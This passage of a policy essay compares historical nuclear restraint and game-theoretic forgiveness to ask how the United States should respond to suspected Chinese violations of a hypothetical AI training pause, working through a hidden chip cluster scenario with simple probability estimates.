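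John F. Kennedy did something similar on June 10, 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The Soviet press printed the speech, and Moscow stopped jamming most Western radio broadcasts. The two countries signed the hotline agreement on June 20, and they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on August 5.

Conditions were unusually good for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop atmospheric testing. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, who were already exchanging letters about a test ban. Both countries had recently finished large series of tests, so they gave up little by pausing. Each could detect the other's large atmospheric tests from abroad by their fallout, so neither had to let inspectors in.

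In an earlier pause, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing in late 1958. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and two days later it began a series of dozens of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have prepared for months while the others were still holding back. The United States had said at the end of 1959 that it considered itself free to resume, so the Soviet Union did not quite break a promise, but American officials concluded that a country could use a pause to prepare secretly for breakout.

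The largest success came in 1991. On September 27, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty or inspections.

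Both leaders wanted to remove these weapons anyway. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and neither government wanted Soviet warheads scattered among new countries. With the Warsaw Pact gone, American nuclear artillery in Germany had almost no targets left. Both countries continued the restraint under new leaders, although Washington later accused Russia of failing to carry out all its promises. Nobody could check the storage sites, so a state could have kept a reserve while its rival dismantled weapons.

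Under similar conditions, the US Navy might announce that it would keep autonomous attack drones out of the Taiwan Strait for six months and invite China to do the same. Both navies could watch the strait, and either could send its drones back within days if the other cheated. A promise to remove an autonomous mode from the drones' software would be a much weaker first step, because the other side could not check whether it had been kept.

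The Center for American Progress suggests another step that needs little verification, which is for both countries to publish research on keeping AI under control. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China doesn't, because Chinese models could become safer. But China would then gain knowledge without sharing any, and methods that make a model follow orders reliably would also improve a battle-planning model. The United States could still start this way without giving up much if American companies withheld the details most useful to a military.

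### Does a mild response reward cheating?

One argument for a mild response is that a harsh one punishes a state that has complied if the alarm was false. A harsh response can also strengthen officials in the accused country who never wanted the agreement. A mild response keeps the inspectors in place and gives a government that has lost control of a laboratory or a military unit time to stop the violation. The SA-5 dispute ended after a mild response.

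Iklé's argument about deterrence, however, is a reason to punish violations. In the INF dispute, three years of private and public complaints did not stop Russia from deploying its missile or save the treaty. A government that tolerates one violation may also find it harder to convince its rival that it will punish the next.

Game theory helps to show how forgiving a state can safely be. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod popularized tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. But one mistake can start a long exchange of retaliation. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that a more generous version, which sometimes ignores a violation, does better when players make mistakes.

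The earlier model's modest prize gives a rough limit. A state earns 3 points a year when both comply and 5 when it cheats unnoticed, so it gains 2 by cheating for a year. Suppose that its rival answers by cheating for one year in return, and that the first state, now complying again, earns 0 that year instead of 3. If the rival answers with probability r, the expected loss is 3r. Cheating doesn't pay if

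3r ≥ 2

The rival must therefore answer at least two-thirds of violations and can forgive up to a third. If both sides forgive a third, a mistaken response leads on average to only two further acts of retaliation. If both always answered, the retaliation would continue until one side made another mistake.

With the large prize of 9 points, the state gains 6 by cheating and loses at most 3 from a one-year response. Even certain retaliation would not deter it unless the response lasted at least two years. The points are invented and the calculation ignores the lower value of future years, but it suggests that a mild response is safer for small violations than for ones that could decide a war.

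Much of the disagreement also comes from using "mild" for both a weak response and a slow one. A private demand for access within two weeks is gentler in tone than five years of public protest, but it is less useful to a violator because it leaves little time.

### A suspected hidden cluster

Suppose the two countries have agreed to pause the training of more capable models and to register every large cluster of chips. American analysts then find signs of 20,000 unregistered chips beside an aluminium smelter in northern China. The smelter uses so much power that it could mask the power used by the chips. The analysts' estimate of the chance of a violation rises from 10 percent to 50 percent.

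In the severe response, the president publicly accuses China, suspends the agreement and orders American companies to restart training. China denies the charge, sends the inspectors home and restarts its own programme. The United States has lost no training time to China if the accusation is right, but if the accusation is wrong, the United States has destroyed a working agreement and been the first to break the pause. Without inspectors, it may never find out whether the accusation was right.

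In the mild response, the United States privately gives China the site's location and asks for a visit within two weeks. The process, including a second visit, takes six weeks, and American companies keep to the pause throughout. Beijing might refuse even if it was honest, because the smelter could also supply a secret military site. If an honest government would let inspectors in 80 percent of the time and a cheating one 20 percent, a refusal would raise the analysts' estimate of the probability that China was cheating from 50 to 80 percent. If China agreed and the inspectors found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 11 percent, assuming a cheating state could hide the chips from them half the time.

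Let A be the loss from wrecking an agreement with an honest rival, D the extra harm from answering a real violation six weeks later, and p the chance that China is cheating. The severe response is better if

pD > (1 − p)A

At 50 percent, that requires D to be larger than A. The threshold falls to a quarter of A after a refusal and rises to eight times A after a clean visit. Asking first is therefore worthwhile unless a six-week delay could do more damage than the end of the agreement.

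Whether they could depends on when the suspicion arises. If the United States takes two months to notice the cluster and three to restart training, the severe response takes five months in total and the mild one six and a half. In Gan's example, China would need 8.61 months to catch up if it started cheating after one year of compliance, so either response would be in time. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, and the mild response would be too late. These are worst cases, because Gan's catch-up times are based on all of a country's growing compute, and a single hidden cluster would have far less.

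American companies could recover the lost time by preparing to restart while the inspectors were at work. If the preparations cut the restart that follows the six weeks from three months to one and a half, the mild response would also take five months. Chinese intelligence might notice the preparations and suspect that Washington was planning its own breakout. Washington could reduce that risk by telling Beijing about them in the same private message that asks for the visit. The message would also give the date on which training would resume if the inspectors had still not been let in.
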